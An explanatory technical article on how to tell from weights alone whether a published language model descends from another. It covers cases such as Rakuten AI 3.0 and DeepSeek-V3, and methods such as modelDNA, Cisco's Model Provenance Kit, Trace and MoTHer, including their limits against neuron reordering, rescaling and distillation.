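On 17 March 2026, the Japanese company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0, a large language model developed with government support. In its press release, Rakuten (2026) described the model as Japan's largest high-performance AI model, built partly on the best of "the open source community". Neither the press release nor the model card (Rakuten, 2026) names a parent model. The card lists 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at a time, the same figures as for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.

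Rakuten's configuration file provided a more direct clue. According to Huxiu's *中国模型，全球底座* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, developers noticed within hours that the file's model_type entry was deepseek_v3. The Taiwanese technology site Kocpc reported that the file also had the same architecture name, number of layers (61) and hidden size (7,168) as DeepSeek-V3. Huxiu adds that Rakuten later uploaded a NOTICE file acknowledging DeepSeek's copyright.

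The configuration file alone doesn't prove that Rakuten started from DeepSeek's weights. The model_type entry determines which code builds the network, and a developer who trained the same design from scratch could use the same entry. Companies do borrow designs. Huxiu mentions Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model from the American company Thinking Machines, whose documentation credits DeepSeek-V3 for part of its architecture. The NOTICE file is stronger evidence because Rakuten added it, although a copyright notice can cover code as well as weights. Rakuten and DeepSeek have both published their weights, so anyone with enough storage can compare them directly.

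Huxiu reports a similar case from September 2026, when the Saudi company HUMAIN presented its model HUMAIN M3 as entirely Saudi. Readers pointed out that it had 428 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, the same counts as M3 from the Chinese company MiniMax. The person who had announced the model then confirmed that HUMAIN had built it on MiniMax's model.

Rakuten could have removed most of these clues before uploading the model. An uploader can delete _name_or_path, leave base_model empty and remove every mention of the parent from the card without changing how the model runs. Naming a false parent is just as easy. Changing model_type takes slightly more work because the software uses it to find the right code, but an uploader can supply the same code under a new name. An earlier version of a file may survive in the repository's history, unless the uploader starts a new repository.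 The number of layers and the matrix sizes are harder to falsify because they have to match the weight files. But thousands of models can have the same dimensions, including models with no common ancestor, so those entries can narrow the search to a design without identifying the parent.

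## What comparing weights shows about relatedness

Two models trained separately from scratch can have identical configuration files, but their weights have almost nothing in common. A model and its fine-tune, by contrast, have nearly the same weights throughout. Comparing weights can therefore show whether two models are related in many cases where their names and configuration files can't.

### Why a fine-tune stays close to its parent

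Training a model from scratch starts with matrices of random numbers and adjusts them in many small steps. Many different sets of weights would work about equally well, and the random start largely determines which of them the training reaches. Two developers who use the same design, and even the same data, therefore end up with very different weights. A fine-tune starts from its parent's finished weights, and its training is usually short, so its weights stay close to the parent's. Bin Adil and Aamir credit earlier work on the HuRef method with establishing that ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback barely change the direction of a base model's weights.

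"Direction" has its geometric meaning here. If a = (a₁, …, aₙ) lists all the weights of one model and b lists those of another, each list is a point in a space with n dimensions. Euclidean distance is the straight line between the two points:

d(a, b) = √((a₁ − b₁)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²)

Cosine similarity compares the directions in which the points lie from the origin:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

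Here ‖a‖ is the length of a, or √(a₁² + … + aₙ²). Distance depends on the size and number of the weights, so a distance of 5 may be small for one design and large for another. Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, and multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change it.

In the six-model example, A's weights were 0.50, −1.20, 0.80 and 0.30, and those of its fine-tune B were 0.53, −1.18, 0.80 and 0.26. The distance between them is √0.0029, or about 0.05, and the cosine is 2.399 / (1.556 × 1.543), or 0.999. Suppose a seventh model, G, has the same shape as A but was trained from a separate random start, with weights 1.10, 0.40, −0.30 and 0.90. Its distance from A is 2.12 and its cosine with A is 0.04.

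With only four weights, G could easily have come out closer to A by chance. The cosine of two random lists of n numbers is typically about 1/√n, which is 0.5 for four numbers but only 0.0014 for half a million. The cosine between unrelated real models is not always this close to zero. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) reports a cosine of 0.089 between LLaMA-2 7B and OpenLLaMA, an independent model of the same design, and 0.158 between LLaMA-3 8B and Mistral 7B. It is unclear why these values are so far above chance, but they are still far below those of fine-tunes, which are close to 1.

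*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) turns the comparison of weights into a formal test of whether two models started training from separate random weights. Under certain assumptions about the models' design and training, a program simulates many versions of each model that would have been just as likely if the starts were separate, then checks how often the simulated versions are as similar as the real pair. If none of 999 simulated pairs is that similar, the probability of such a similarity arising by chance is at most 1 in 1,000. This result holds whatever data the developers used, and the test still works after long fine-tuning.

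### Copies with reordered neurons

All these comparisons match each weight with the one at the same position in the other model, so someone can hide a copy by reordering its neurons, which doesn't affect the outputs. Suppose A's four weights belong to a layer with two neurons. The first neuron's weights are 0.50 and −1.20, and the second's are 0.80 and 0.30. Swapping the neurons gives the third row of this table.

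| Model | Weights | Distance from A | Cosine with A | Singular values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, −1.20, 0.80, 0.30 | 0 | 1 | 1.30, 0.85 |
| B, a fine-tune of A | 0.53, −1.18, 0.80, 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.999 | 1.30, 0.83 |
| A with its neurons swapped | 0.80, 0.30, 0.50, −1.20 | 2.16 | 0.03 | 1.30, 0.85 |
| G, unrelated to A | 1.10, 0.40, −0.30, 0.90 | 2.12 | 0.04 | 1.17, 0.95 |

Distance and cosine both make the disguised copy look slightly less related to A than G does, but the copy's singular values are exactly the same as A's. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions. A two-by-two matrix turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse, and the singular values are half the ellipse's greatest width and half its smallest width. Swapping the two neurons swaps the axes of the plot, which flips the ellipse without changing its widths.

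But singular values contain much less information than the weights. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million weights but only 4,096 singular values, and unrelated matrices can have fairly similar ones, as A and G do. In *SELF* (2025), Zhang and Zheng combine singular values with eigenvalues, a related quantity. When they reordered a whole model, its fingerprint changed by only 0.0049, and it never changed by more than 0.0259 in their tests of such disguises. HuRef instead computes combinations of a model's matrices that stay the same when the neurons change places, according to the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025).

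Rescaling is another disguise. In some networks, a developer can multiply all the weights leading into a neuron by ten and divide all those leading out of it by ten without affecting the outputs. This does change the singular values. Thakur and Khoury therefore compare products of matrices that neither disguise affects. Their method uses the fact that each block of a modern language model adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. One part of the block computes this correction with a matrix leading into the hidden neurons, W_in, and another leading out, W_out. Their product is

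M = W_out W_in

Reordering the neurons turns W_in into P W_in and W_out into W_out Pᵀ, where P is a matrix that only changes the order. Because Pᵀ undoes P, the product is still M. Rescaling cancels out in the same way.

M can't serve as a fingerprint yet, because training gives even unrelated models a similar component in it, a multiple of the identity matrix. Thakur and Khoury subtract this component:

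R = M − (tr(M) / d) × I

Here tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries, d is the number of rows in M, and I is the identity matrix. What remains after the subtraction is called a centered residual signature. The lineage score is the cosine of two models' signatures, averaged over matching blocks. Among independently trained small language models, the subtraction lowered the average similarity from 0.027 to 0.0015.

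The researchers trained the models for their main tests themselves so that they would know the ancestry for certain. One test used 52 pairs of small networks. In 30 of these, one model descended from the other, and the remaining 22 paired a model with an independent one or with a distilled student. Another test used language models of about 30 million weights, with 21 related and 24 unrelated pairs. In both tests, every related pair scored higher than every unrelated one. In the language model test, the lowest score for a descendant was 0.855, after pruning had removed 70% of the weights, and the highest score for an unrelated pair was 0.004.

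Thakur and Khoury then disguised the copies by rescaling the small networks' neurons by factors between 0.5 and 2. This made a simple comparison of singular values rank every unrelated pair above every related one. They also reordered neurons in public fine-tunes from four model families with seven or eight billion weights. The ordinary cosine lost more than 93% of its signal, while their own score did not change measurably.

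They also compared LLaMA-2-7B with ten public models. Meta's chat version scored 0.995, and Vicuna, another fine-tune, scored 0.996. CodeLlama, which Meta made by training LLaMA-2 much further on code, scored only 0.336. All seven independent models scored near zero. The text gives their scores as below 0.00005, but a table lists 0.0004 for one version of OpenLLaMA. CodeLlama's score is still more than 800 times higher than that, so the case study supports the method, although it includes only three descendants, all from one family.

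A determined person could still hide a copy. In a test on small networks, Thakur and Khoury searched for changes that would lower the lineage score while preserving the outputs. They brought the score down to the level of an unrelated model with a 1.5% increase in the network's error, and clearly below that level with a 12% increase.

Their signature also fails if someone rotates the internal coordinates that the blocks use to exchange information. They argue that this rotation would normally change the outputs, because each block has learned a separate scaling factor for each coordinate. But in Llama-type models, someone could first multiply those factors into the next matrix and set them all to 1. The rotation would then leave the outputs unchanged.

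### Comparing models without downloading them

Downloading two whole models for every comparison would be slow. Bin Adil and Aamir designed modelDNA, released in July 2026, to download only 100–300 MB of the 15 GB in a typical model with seven billion weights. It takes about two minutes on an ordinary connection and needs no graphics processor.

The program first reads the index at the start of each safetensors file. Developers name matrices differently, so it translates the names into standard roles, such as the query matrix in the attention part of layer 12. (Attention is how a language model relates the words in a text to each other.) The program then uses the role, layer and size of each matrix to choose 32 blocks of 16,384 consecutive weights, or 524,288 weights in all, and downloads only the parts of the file that contain them.

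The choice of positions does not depend on the weights, so modelDNA samples the same positions in any two models with matrices of the same shape. If it chose new random positions for each model, even two exact copies would look unrelated. With matching positions, the cosine of the two samples is a good estimate of the cosine of the full matrices.

The same procedure works for quantized copies in the GGUF format, after the program converts the sampled blocks back to ordinary numbers and restores the order of the rows. For the four-bit Mistral copy, the program read only 149 MB. The copy's cosine similarity was 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model, and 0.003 is about what chance would produce in a sample of this size.

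The fingerprint contains four kinds of measurement, because each survives different changes.

| Signal | What modelDNA stores | Changes it should survive |
|---|---|---|
| Standard-deviation curves | how widely the weights vary in each layer's main matrices | fine-tuning and long further training |
| Small vectors | scaling factors and biases, which the program reads in full | heavy further training |
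| Sampled weights | the weights at the chosen positions | ordinary fine-tuning |
| Singular values | the 32 largest for a sample of layers | reordering and rotation |

modelDNA's fast mode protects less well against reordering because it estimates the singular values from a band of 192 rows, and moving rows into or out of that band changes the result. The full mode uses the whole matrix.

To judge a pair, the program averages the similarities within each kind of signal, giving s₁ to s₄, and converts them into a probability of descent:

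p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄

Bin Adil and Aamir fitted the constants b and w₁ to w₄ on artificial pairs of models. They did not allow w₁ to w₄ to be negative, so greater similarity never lowers the probability. If the program cannot compute a signal, it uses that signal's average among unrelated models. This makes false matches less likely but causes the program to miss some real ones.

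The program counts a probability of at least 0.90 as a match. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it abstains and reports the evidence as suggestive but not conclusive. Bin Adil and Aamir set the threshold high because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed derivative. They describe even a match only as statistically consistent with descent.

The test of modelDNA used 15 public models from six families, with parents established from the publishers' documentation. The program compared each model with eight possible bases. Thirteen of the models counted toward the score. The 107 negative cases paired these models with bases from other families, or paired two bases from different families. The negative cases excluded wrong bases from the right family, such as a later version of Mistral paired with a fine-tune of the first version, because those models are related.

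modelDNA made no errors at the 0.90 threshold. It matched all 13 models, ranking the true parent first each time, and none of the 107 negative pairs. The lowest probability for a true parent was 0.943, for Google's gemma-2b-it, and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.660. Bin Adil and Aamir describe the abstention band as empty in this test, but 0.660 lies inside it, so modelDNA would have labeled at least one unrelated pair "suggestive". The test's small size also limits what the absence of errors can establish.

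modelDNA could not determine the parentage of the two models left out of the score. One, SOLAR-10.7B, has 48 layers, but its developers made it by extending a 32-layer model. modelDNA reported no match and noted the different number of layers. The other was a quantized copy in the GPTQ format, whose packed weights modelDNA cannot unpack. modelDNA ranked the right parent first on the remaining signals but abstained.

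Two of the 13 scored models also got imprecise verdicts. AlphaMonarch-7B descends from a merge of several Mistral fine-tunes, and modelDNA placed it in the right family but did not recognize the merge. A separate part of the program can estimate the proportions of a merge if the user supplies the possible parents. The program labeled Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b, a fine-tune, as a quantized copy because its cosine with Llama-2-7b was 0.9998. Very light fine-tuning can change the weights less than the rounding in quantization does.

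### Screening by design before weights

Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit*, a free tool released in 2026, first compares two models' configuration files. If the files describe exactly the same design, or designs of the same family with matching dimensions, the tool reports a "Confirmed Match" without using the weights. This saves time but is a poor test of descent because, as Cisco points out, a configuration file cannot show whether a developer copied the weights or trained new ones.

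If the designs differ enough, the kit compares five features of the weights.

- Embedding anchor similarity. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents one vocabulary entry inside the model. The kit selects some entries, measures how similar their embeddings are to each other, and checks whether the other model has the same pattern of similarities.
- Embedding norm distribution compares how many embeddings of each length the two models have, which partly reflects how often words occurred in the training text.
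- Norm layer fingerprint is the cosine of the models' normalization weights, which change little in fine-tuning.
- Layer energy profile compares how the overall size of the weights rises and falls from the first layer to the last.
- Weight-value cosine. In its announcement, Cisco describes this as a direct comparison of weights in some of the layers. The kit's documentation gives it a slightly different name and describes a comparison of statistical summaries of each layer.

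The kit combines these features into a score between 0 and 1, and treats anything above 0.75 as a high-confidence match. If the kit cannot compute a feature, it omits that feature and gives the others more weight, whereas modelDNA substitutes a value typical of unrelated models. The kit also compares the two models' vocabularies but leaves the result out of the score, because independent models often share a vocabulary. StableLM and Pythia, for example, use the same tokenizer.

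Users can compare two models directly or search a catalog of about 150 base models, which come from more than 45 families and have between 135 million and over 70 billion weights. Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs, using a threshold of 0.70. The kit recognized all the fine-tunes in the test that other organizations had released under new names. It also correctly classified Llama-2 and its independent reproduction OpenLLaMA as unrelated, presumably because some detail in their configuration files differs.

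Cisco's toolkit classified 107 of the 111 pairs correctly, or 96.4%. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* adds that 98.1% of the pairs it labeled as related were in fact related, and that it found 94.6% of all related pairs. These figures imply that it missed three related pairs and wrongly matched one unrelated pair. Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into a 4-layer model half as wide, or rebuilding the vocabulary for a specialized field. Such changes could explain the missed pairs but are unlikely to explain the false match.

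Cisco used the same 111 pairs to decide how much each feature should count, so accuracy on new pairs would probably be somewhat lower. Its definition of provenance also includes formal distillation, but for someone interested only in descent by weights, it would be correct not to match a distilled student that started from fresh weights.

A later study, *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), used a larger catalog and avoided the problem with the architecture screen by using only the weight features. It examined 37 of Nvidia's Nemotron models. According to their documentation, 22 descend from Qwen, six from Llama and nine from Nvidia's own base models. For each, the researchers found its 15 closest matches in a catalog of 184 models, 12% of them Qwen. On average, Qwen models made up 20.9% of these matches for the Qwen descendants, 11.9% for Nvidia's own line and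 0% for the Llama descendants. None of 100,000 random reassignments of the models to the three groups produced an equally strong ordering.

This shows that the features still reflect ancestry after another company has trained and renamed a model. But the evidence applies to groups rather than individual models, because the ranges overlap. The Qwen share for individual Qwen descendants ranged from 7% to 33%, and some models from Nvidia's own line also reached 33%. Chang and colleagues say that similar weights alone don't prove that one model descends from another.

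### Similar layers without shared weights

Measures that summarize whole layers can produce high scores for models that share no weights. This matters for the dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE, in which an anonymous group's evidence included a correlation of 0.927 between that model's standard-deviation curves and those of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, the group gave about 0.3 to 0.7 as the range for unrelated models, which made 0.927 look exceptional.

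*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) later applied the same method to 27 pairs of models from different organizations. Fifteen pairs had correlations above 0.7, and five had correlations above 0.927. The highest was 0.956, for LLaMA-2-7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B. The two groups computed the curves differently, which may explain part of the gap between their results. Still, a correlation of 0.927 is weak evidence of descent unless other measurements support it.

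Chen and colleagues propose a measure called Trace. For each matrix W in each layer they compute

t(W) = √(σ₁² + … + σₙ²)

where σ₁ to σₙ are the singular values. This equals the square root of the sum of all the squared weights, so a program can compute it quickly without finding the singular values. The results form a curve from the first layer to the last. If one model has fewer layers, they stretch its curve to the same length. They then correlate the two models' curves for each of seven types of matrix and average the correlations.

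A matrix's weights usually average close to zero, so t(W) is almost proportional to their standard deviation. Trace therefore measures nearly the same thing as the curves in the Pangu analysis, and its results must differ mainly because of which matrices it uses and how it combines them. modelDNA also computes a separate correlation for each type of matrix, so its curves may behave more like Trace.

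The average Trace score was 0.31 for the 27 unrelated pairs and 0.65 for ten pairs of different-sized models from the same series, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. For 20 pairs of a base model and its fine-tune, the score was never below 0.997. The study's total of more than 110 pairs includes a second version of each pair with random noise added, but these copies are not independent evidence.

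Trace improves on the older method mainly in telling models of the same series from unrelated ones. If one picks a pair of each kind at random, the same-series pair has the higher Trace score 85% of the time, compared with 65.5% for the older method. But developers usually train the different sizes in a series separately, using a similar recipe, so a middling score suggests a common maker rather than common weights. Trace adds little for finding derivatives, because the older method already separated fine-tunes perfectly from same-series pairs. Middling Trace scores can also be fragile. The score for Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B fell from 0.617 to 0.029 after the researchers added noise.

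A more direct comparison of attention matrices, included for reference, scored nine of the ten same-series pairs below 0.1. The exception was Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral-8×7B, which scored 0.667. Mistral may have built Mixtral partly from Mistral-7B's weights, which would make Mixtral a real descendant.

Chen and colleagues also developed a measure of how far a fine-tune has moved from its base. For each matrix, they take the 256 directions with the largest singular values and calculate how well these line up with the corresponding directions in the other model. The score, which they call subspace alignment, comes from the directions and layers that line up worst. It was 0.976 for a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on 5,200 examples and 0.889 for one fine-tuned on 52,000. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which Alibaba trained much more heavily, it was 0.184.

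Two related models can have a low alignment score. Quantizing Qwen2.5-7B to four bits, without any training, lowered its alignment with the original to 0.357, while Trace stayed at 1.000. Alignment is therefore useful for estimating how much someone has altered a model, once another comparison has established that the two models are related.

### Cases that weights cannot settle

Distillation leaves no trace of the teacher in the student's weights. In Thakur and Khoury's tests, distilled students had an average lineage score of 0.002 with their teachers, compared with 0.003 for independent models. The students were not especially good imitators, since distillation raised their agreement with the teacher's preferred next word by only 1.4 percentage points, to 79%. But a student that starts from fresh random weights would have no more of the teacher's weights even if it imitated the teacher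 better.

Chen and colleagues report a Trace score of 0.999 between DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. DeepSeek made the first, a distilled model, by training the second on answers from its R1 model. From the high score, one can correctly conclude that the distilled model derives from Qwen, but can learn nothing about R1.

Comparing weights layer by layer can also fail when a model's depth changes. SOLAR contains inherited weights, but its inserted layers shift the later ones, so comparing its layer 20 with its parent's layer 20 no longer matches the right matrices. modelDNA does not search for corresponding layers, and the centered residual signature requires both models to have the same depth and width. Trace can compare models of different depths, but only by their general profile. *Independence Tests for Language Models* describes a second test that matches hidden neurons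 by their activity instead of their position. It works across different architectures and can identify which parts of two models are related, but unlike the first test, it does not give exact probabilities.

A catalog search can also miss a derivative because its base is not in the catalog. modelDNA's catalog has only 37 base models. Its developers had planned for 41, but four were available only in an older file format that the program cannot read. According to the description of Cisco's fingerprint collection on Hugging Face, new or rare designs may not match anything until the company adds them. "No match" therefore means only that the program found no relative in its catalog. Two fine-tunes of a missing base would still match each other in a direct comparison, but someone would first have to suspect that they were related.

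## Telling the parent from siblings and earlier ancestors

When a comparison of weights shows that two models are related, one may be the parent of the other, both may be fine-tunes of a third model, or several generations may lie between them. Distance alone can't distinguish these cases. It is the same from A to B as from B to A, so it can't show which model descends from the other, and a model's closest relative is often not its parent.

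### When the closest model is not the parent

In the six-model example, B and C are fine-tunes of A, D is a quantized copy of B, E is a merge of B and C, and F is a re-upload of C. This table compares each model's actual parent with the model whose weights are closest.

| Model | Actual parent | Distance to parent | Closest model | Distance to closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | 0.054 | D, B's own child | 0.030 |
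| C | A | 0.062 | F, a copy of C | 0 |
| D | B | 0.030 | B | 0.030 |
| E | B and C | 0.041 | A, B and C, tied | 0.041 |
| F | C | 0 | C | 0 |

Choosing the closest model as the parent gives the right parent for D and F. But it makes B a child of its own quantized copy, makes C and F each other's parents, and gives no answer for E.

Siblings cause a different problem. Suppose a parent has weights p and two fine-tunes have weights p + u and p + v, so that u and v are the changes made by training. If ρ is the cosine between u and v, the squared distance between the siblings is

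‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2ρ‖u‖‖v‖

If the two changes are equally large and unrelated (ρ = 0), the siblings are about 1.4 times as far from each other as from the parent, so the closest model to each sibling is the parent. If ρ is above 0.5, the siblings are closer to each other than to the parent.

Such a high cosine is likely when a developer fine-tunes the same model several times on the same data with slightly different settings. For example, if B's maker repeats the training at a slightly higher learning rate, the new model might be 0.54, −1.17, 0.80 and 0.25, which is 0.017 from B but 0.071 from A. Changing only the random seed may not be enough to cause the problem. When Horwitz and colleagues fine-tuned an image model three times with different seeds, the three resulting models were farther from each other than from the parent.

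Base models can also be too similar to tell apart. modelDNA reports a tie when two candidates from the same family pass its threshold and their probabilities differ by no more than 0.03. Bin Adil and Aamir give the example of a fine-tune that matches both Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Mistral-7B-v0.3.

### MoTHer and the direction of training

Neural Lineage, an early method, identifies a model's parent among several candidates. According to *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026), the method needs the child's fine-tuning data, which someone hiding a model's origin is unlikely to provide.

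In 2024, Horwitz and colleagues developed MoTHer, which reconstructs a whole family tree from weights alone. It first groups the models into families by distance. To find the direction of descent within a family, it uses kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values a set of numbers contains. For a model's weights w, with mean μ in each layer, the directional score is the sum over layers of

E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])²

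where E means the average. A layer whose weights follow a bell curve adds 3 to the score, and a layer with more outliers adds more. The researchers observed that the score rises almost steadily while a model learns from broad, general data and falls while it specializes in a narrower task. Of a base model and its specialized fine-tune, the one with the higher score should therefore be the parent.

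MoTHer then weights every possible arrow by the distance between its two models. If an arrow seems to point the wrong way based on the scores, MoTHer adds a penalty of 0.3 times the average distance to its weight. A standard algorithm then finds the set of arrows with the lowest total weight that connects every model to a single root.

This worked well on image models that the researchers had fine-tuned themselves. In four collections of 105 models each, MoTHer placed between 83% and 100% of the links correctly. A link counted as correct only if its direction was also right. The hardest collection mixed full fine-tunes with LoRA fine-tunes.

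But the user has to know what kind of training each model received. For the five early versions of Stable Diffusion, the researchers had to reverse the directional rule because each version had received more general training than the last. MoTHer then recovered three of the four links. It also assumes that the family is a tree, so it can give a merged model only one of its parents. If a parent is missing from the collection, the algorithm still attaches its children to some other model.

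### Rules for charting a public hub

Horwitz and colleagues replaced kurtosis with upload dates in their 2025 atlas and added rules for patterns they had seen on Hugging Face. Their algorithm compares 100 randomly chosen neurons per model, which they found nearly as accurate as comparing all the weights.

1. Group the models into families by distance, and sort each family by creation date. A parent should be older than its children.
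2. Identify quantized copies by their number format and their smaller variety of weight values. Treat them as leaves, meaning models without children.
3. Find models at a distance of zero from each other. Keep the oldest as a possible parent and treat the others as leaves.
4. If a model's parents are already known, as they are for many merges, use them. A model can have several.
5. For every other model, find its closest relatives and use dates to choose among them.

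The last step is to distinguish two patterns that look alike when only distances are available. In a checkpoint sequence, which the researchers call a snake, a developer saves a model at intervals during one training run, and each saved version is the parent of the next. In a parameter sweep, which they call a fan, a developer trains several models from the same parent with different settings.

In a snake, versions that are close in time are also close in weights. The algorithm therefore takes a model's five nearest neighbors and correlates their distance in weights with their distance in time. If the correlation is high, it treats the group as a snake and chooses the closest earlier model. If not, it treats the group as a fan and chooses the oldest neighbor, which is most likely to be the common parent. It skips this test when the distances to the neighbors differ by more than 0.05, and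 chooses the closest earlier model.

The boundary between a high and a low correlation is somewhat arbitrary. The researchers set it at the 60th percentile of the correlations in each family, so about 40% of the models in a family exceed it, regardless of how many are checkpoints.

If the six models were uploaded in alphabetical order, the rules attach B and C to A, D to B, and E to the two parents listed on its card. But the published pseudocode gives a duplicate the same parent as the original, so F, a duplicate of C, would appear beside C instead of below it.

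Horwitz and colleagues tested the algorithm on the families of two small language models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, and of the image generator Stable Diffusion 2. They also removed the rules one at a time to see how much each contributed.

| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Stable Diffusion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attach every model to the parent with the most children | 15.03% | 25.00% | 36.75% |
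| MoTHer | 32.81% | 19.32% | 50.51% |
| Full charting algorithm | 78.87% | 80.44% | 85.10% |
| Without the quantization rule | 70.57% | 36.59% | 84.85% |
| Without the duplicate rule | 67.85% | 75.28% | 88.76% |
| Without the date rule | 75.47% | 80.13% | 80.86% |
| Without separating snakes from fans | 75.09% | 76.03% | 71.72% |
| Without the merge rule | 76.95% | 76.61% | 84.85% |

The algorithm far outperformed MoTHer, which did worse on the Llama family than attaching every model to the most popular parent. But the comparison favors the newer method, because MoTHer had no access to dates or known merge parents.

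The quantization rule matters most for the Llama family, where removing it cuts accuracy by more than half. A quantized copy and its original are almost equally far from every other model, so without the rule the algorithm often attaches a fine-tune to the copy instead of the original. The rule makes almost no difference for Stable Diffusion 2, probably because quantized image models are rare.

Removing the duplicate rule improved the result for Stable Diffusion 2 by 3.7 percentage points. The researchers took this family's neurons only from the attention layers, so the algorithm may have treated models that differ elsewhere as exact copies. Removing the date rule lowered results by only 0.3 to 4.2 points, which is surprisingly little given that dates are the main source of direction. The other steps may still have used dates in that test.

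Even the full algorithm gave about a fifth of the language models the wrong parent. Longer chains are more likely to contain an error. If each link has an 80% chance of being right and errors are independent, a chain of three links is entirely right only 51% of the time. Many of these errors don't matter to someone who only needs to know the root, since a model attached to its sibling or grandparent is still in the right family.

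The test families were also smaller than the real ones. To limit downloads, the researchers kept at most three randomly chosen childless models per parent, which left hundreds of models instead of tens of thousands. In the full families, each model has many more close siblings that the algorithm could mistake for its parent. But the full families also contain many direct children of the root, some of which may be easy to place.

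### Where the charting rules can fail

The date rule is based on the finding that 99.73% of declared parents are older than their children. Horwitz and colleagues found in the same data that 99.41% of quantized copies had no children. Both figures describe models whose uploaders named a parent, so they may not hold for the undeclared derivatives that the algorithm is supposed to place.

The figure for dates is also easy to misread. If one of two models is known to be the parent of the other, the older one is almost certainly the parent. But most pairs in a large family are siblings or more distant relatives, and one model is nearly always older in those pairs too, so a difference in dates doesn't show that either model is the other's parent.

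Hugging Face gave every repository created before 2 March 2022 that date, so GPT-2 and its fine-tunes from before then all appear equally old, and the algorithm can't sort them.

When someone re-uploads a model, the copy gets a new date. After RunwayML removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, other users published copies. flishh, in *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, describes one as a mirror of the deprecated original, and ZXC172, in *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, describes another as an archival re-upload. Both copies are presumably newer than many fine-tunes of the original. A program that relied only on dates would rule them out as parents of those fine-tunes, and might choose the oldest surviving fine-tune as the root.

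The same thing can happen to a small model. If C's owner deletes its repository and later uploads C again, F becomes the older of the two identical models. The algorithm would then treat F as the original and C as the copy.

Creation dates can also be too early. An owner can replace the weights in a 2023 repository with a fine-tune of a model released in 2026, and the creation date will stay the same. The date rule would then exclude the true parent. A program could avoid this by using the repository's change history, which includes the date of each change, according to Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*. The history wouldn't help with re-uploads, because a new repository can start with a new history.

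The rule about quantized copies has a different weakness. The 99.41% figure is a share of quantized models, but the errors occur among the children of the other 0.59%, and a single popular model can have many children. Some quantized copies, including builds that Unsloth publishes, are meant for further training. For example, TraceBack-12b declares one of Unsloth's four-bit copies of Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407 as its parent. The algorithm could get this link right only if someone supplied it.

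The algorithm also takes a merge's parents from the model card rather than inferring them. This contributed little to its accuracy, which fell by at most 3.8 points when the merge rule was removed. But for an undeclared merge, the algorithm would choose one parent and miss the rest.

### Recovering the proportions of a merge

Bin Adil and Aamir developed a way to estimate a merge's proportions from the fingerprints that modelDNA already stores. A merge is a weighted sum of its parents, and because modelDNA samples the same positions in each model, the merge's sample is the same weighted sum of the parents' samples.

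Let y be the sample from the merged model and x₀ to xₖ the samples from the candidate parents. The program looks for proportions α₀ to αₖ that make

y ≈ α₀x₀ + α₁x₁ + … + αₖxₖ

as accurate as possible. It uses least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors. The difficulty is that the candidates usually share a base and are nearly identical, so very different proportions give almost the same sum. Bin Adil and Aamir found that an ordinary fit gave unreliable results.

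They therefore require the proportions to add up to 1, as they do in the usual merging methods if the base counts as a parent. This makes α₀ equal to 1 − α₁ − … − αₖ. Substituting this into the first equation and subtracting x₀ from both sides gives

y − x₀ ≈ α₁(x₁ − x₀) + … + αₖ(xₖ − x₀)

If x₀ is the shared base, the large part that all the models have in common cancels out, so each term describes only what a model changed. Separate fine-tuning runs usually change the weights in nearly unrelated directions, so the program can measure how much of each change the merge contains.

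In the six-model example, E is equally far from A, B and C, but this method can separate them. The changes from A are

- B − A = 0.03, 0.02, 0, −0.04
- C − A = 0.02, −0.03, 0.05, 0
- E − A = 0.025, −0.005, 0.025, −0.02

Half of the first line plus half of the second exactly equals the third, so E is 50% B, 50% C and 0% A. A simple cosine would be almost useless as evidence of a merge, because even A alone has a cosine of 0.9998 with E.

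The program decides whether a model is a merge by calculating what fraction of the best single candidate's error the mixture removes. This fraction is close to 1 for an exact merge and around 0.4 for a merge fine-tuned afterwards. An ordinary fine-tune can score about 0.25, because an irrelevant second candidate always reduces the error a little, so the program reports a merge only at 0.30 or above.

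Bin Adil and Aamir tested the method on three models with known origins. The first, NeuralPipe-7B-slerp, combines two Mistral fine-tunes in proportions that vary by layer. Its maker used slerp, which follows an arc between the parents instead of a straight line, though the difference is tiny for such similar parents. The program estimated overall shares of 64.4% and 35.6%, and the mixture removed 78% of the remaining error. The layer-by-layer estimates followed the published recipe closely, with a correlation of 0.999 for the attention matrices and 0.970 for the other main matrices. The largest visible error in those other matrices was in the first layer, where the two parents are nearly identical and no method could tell their shares apart.

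Monarch-7B was harder because its maker used a method that randomly discards some of each parent's changes. The published proportions are 36%, 34% and 30%, and the program estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%, but it labeled the result ambiguous because the mixture removed only 21.9% of the remaining error. Two of the parents also differed from the shared base in almost the same way (correlation 0.987). A threshold low enough to accept Monarch-7B could also accept ordinary fine-tunes.

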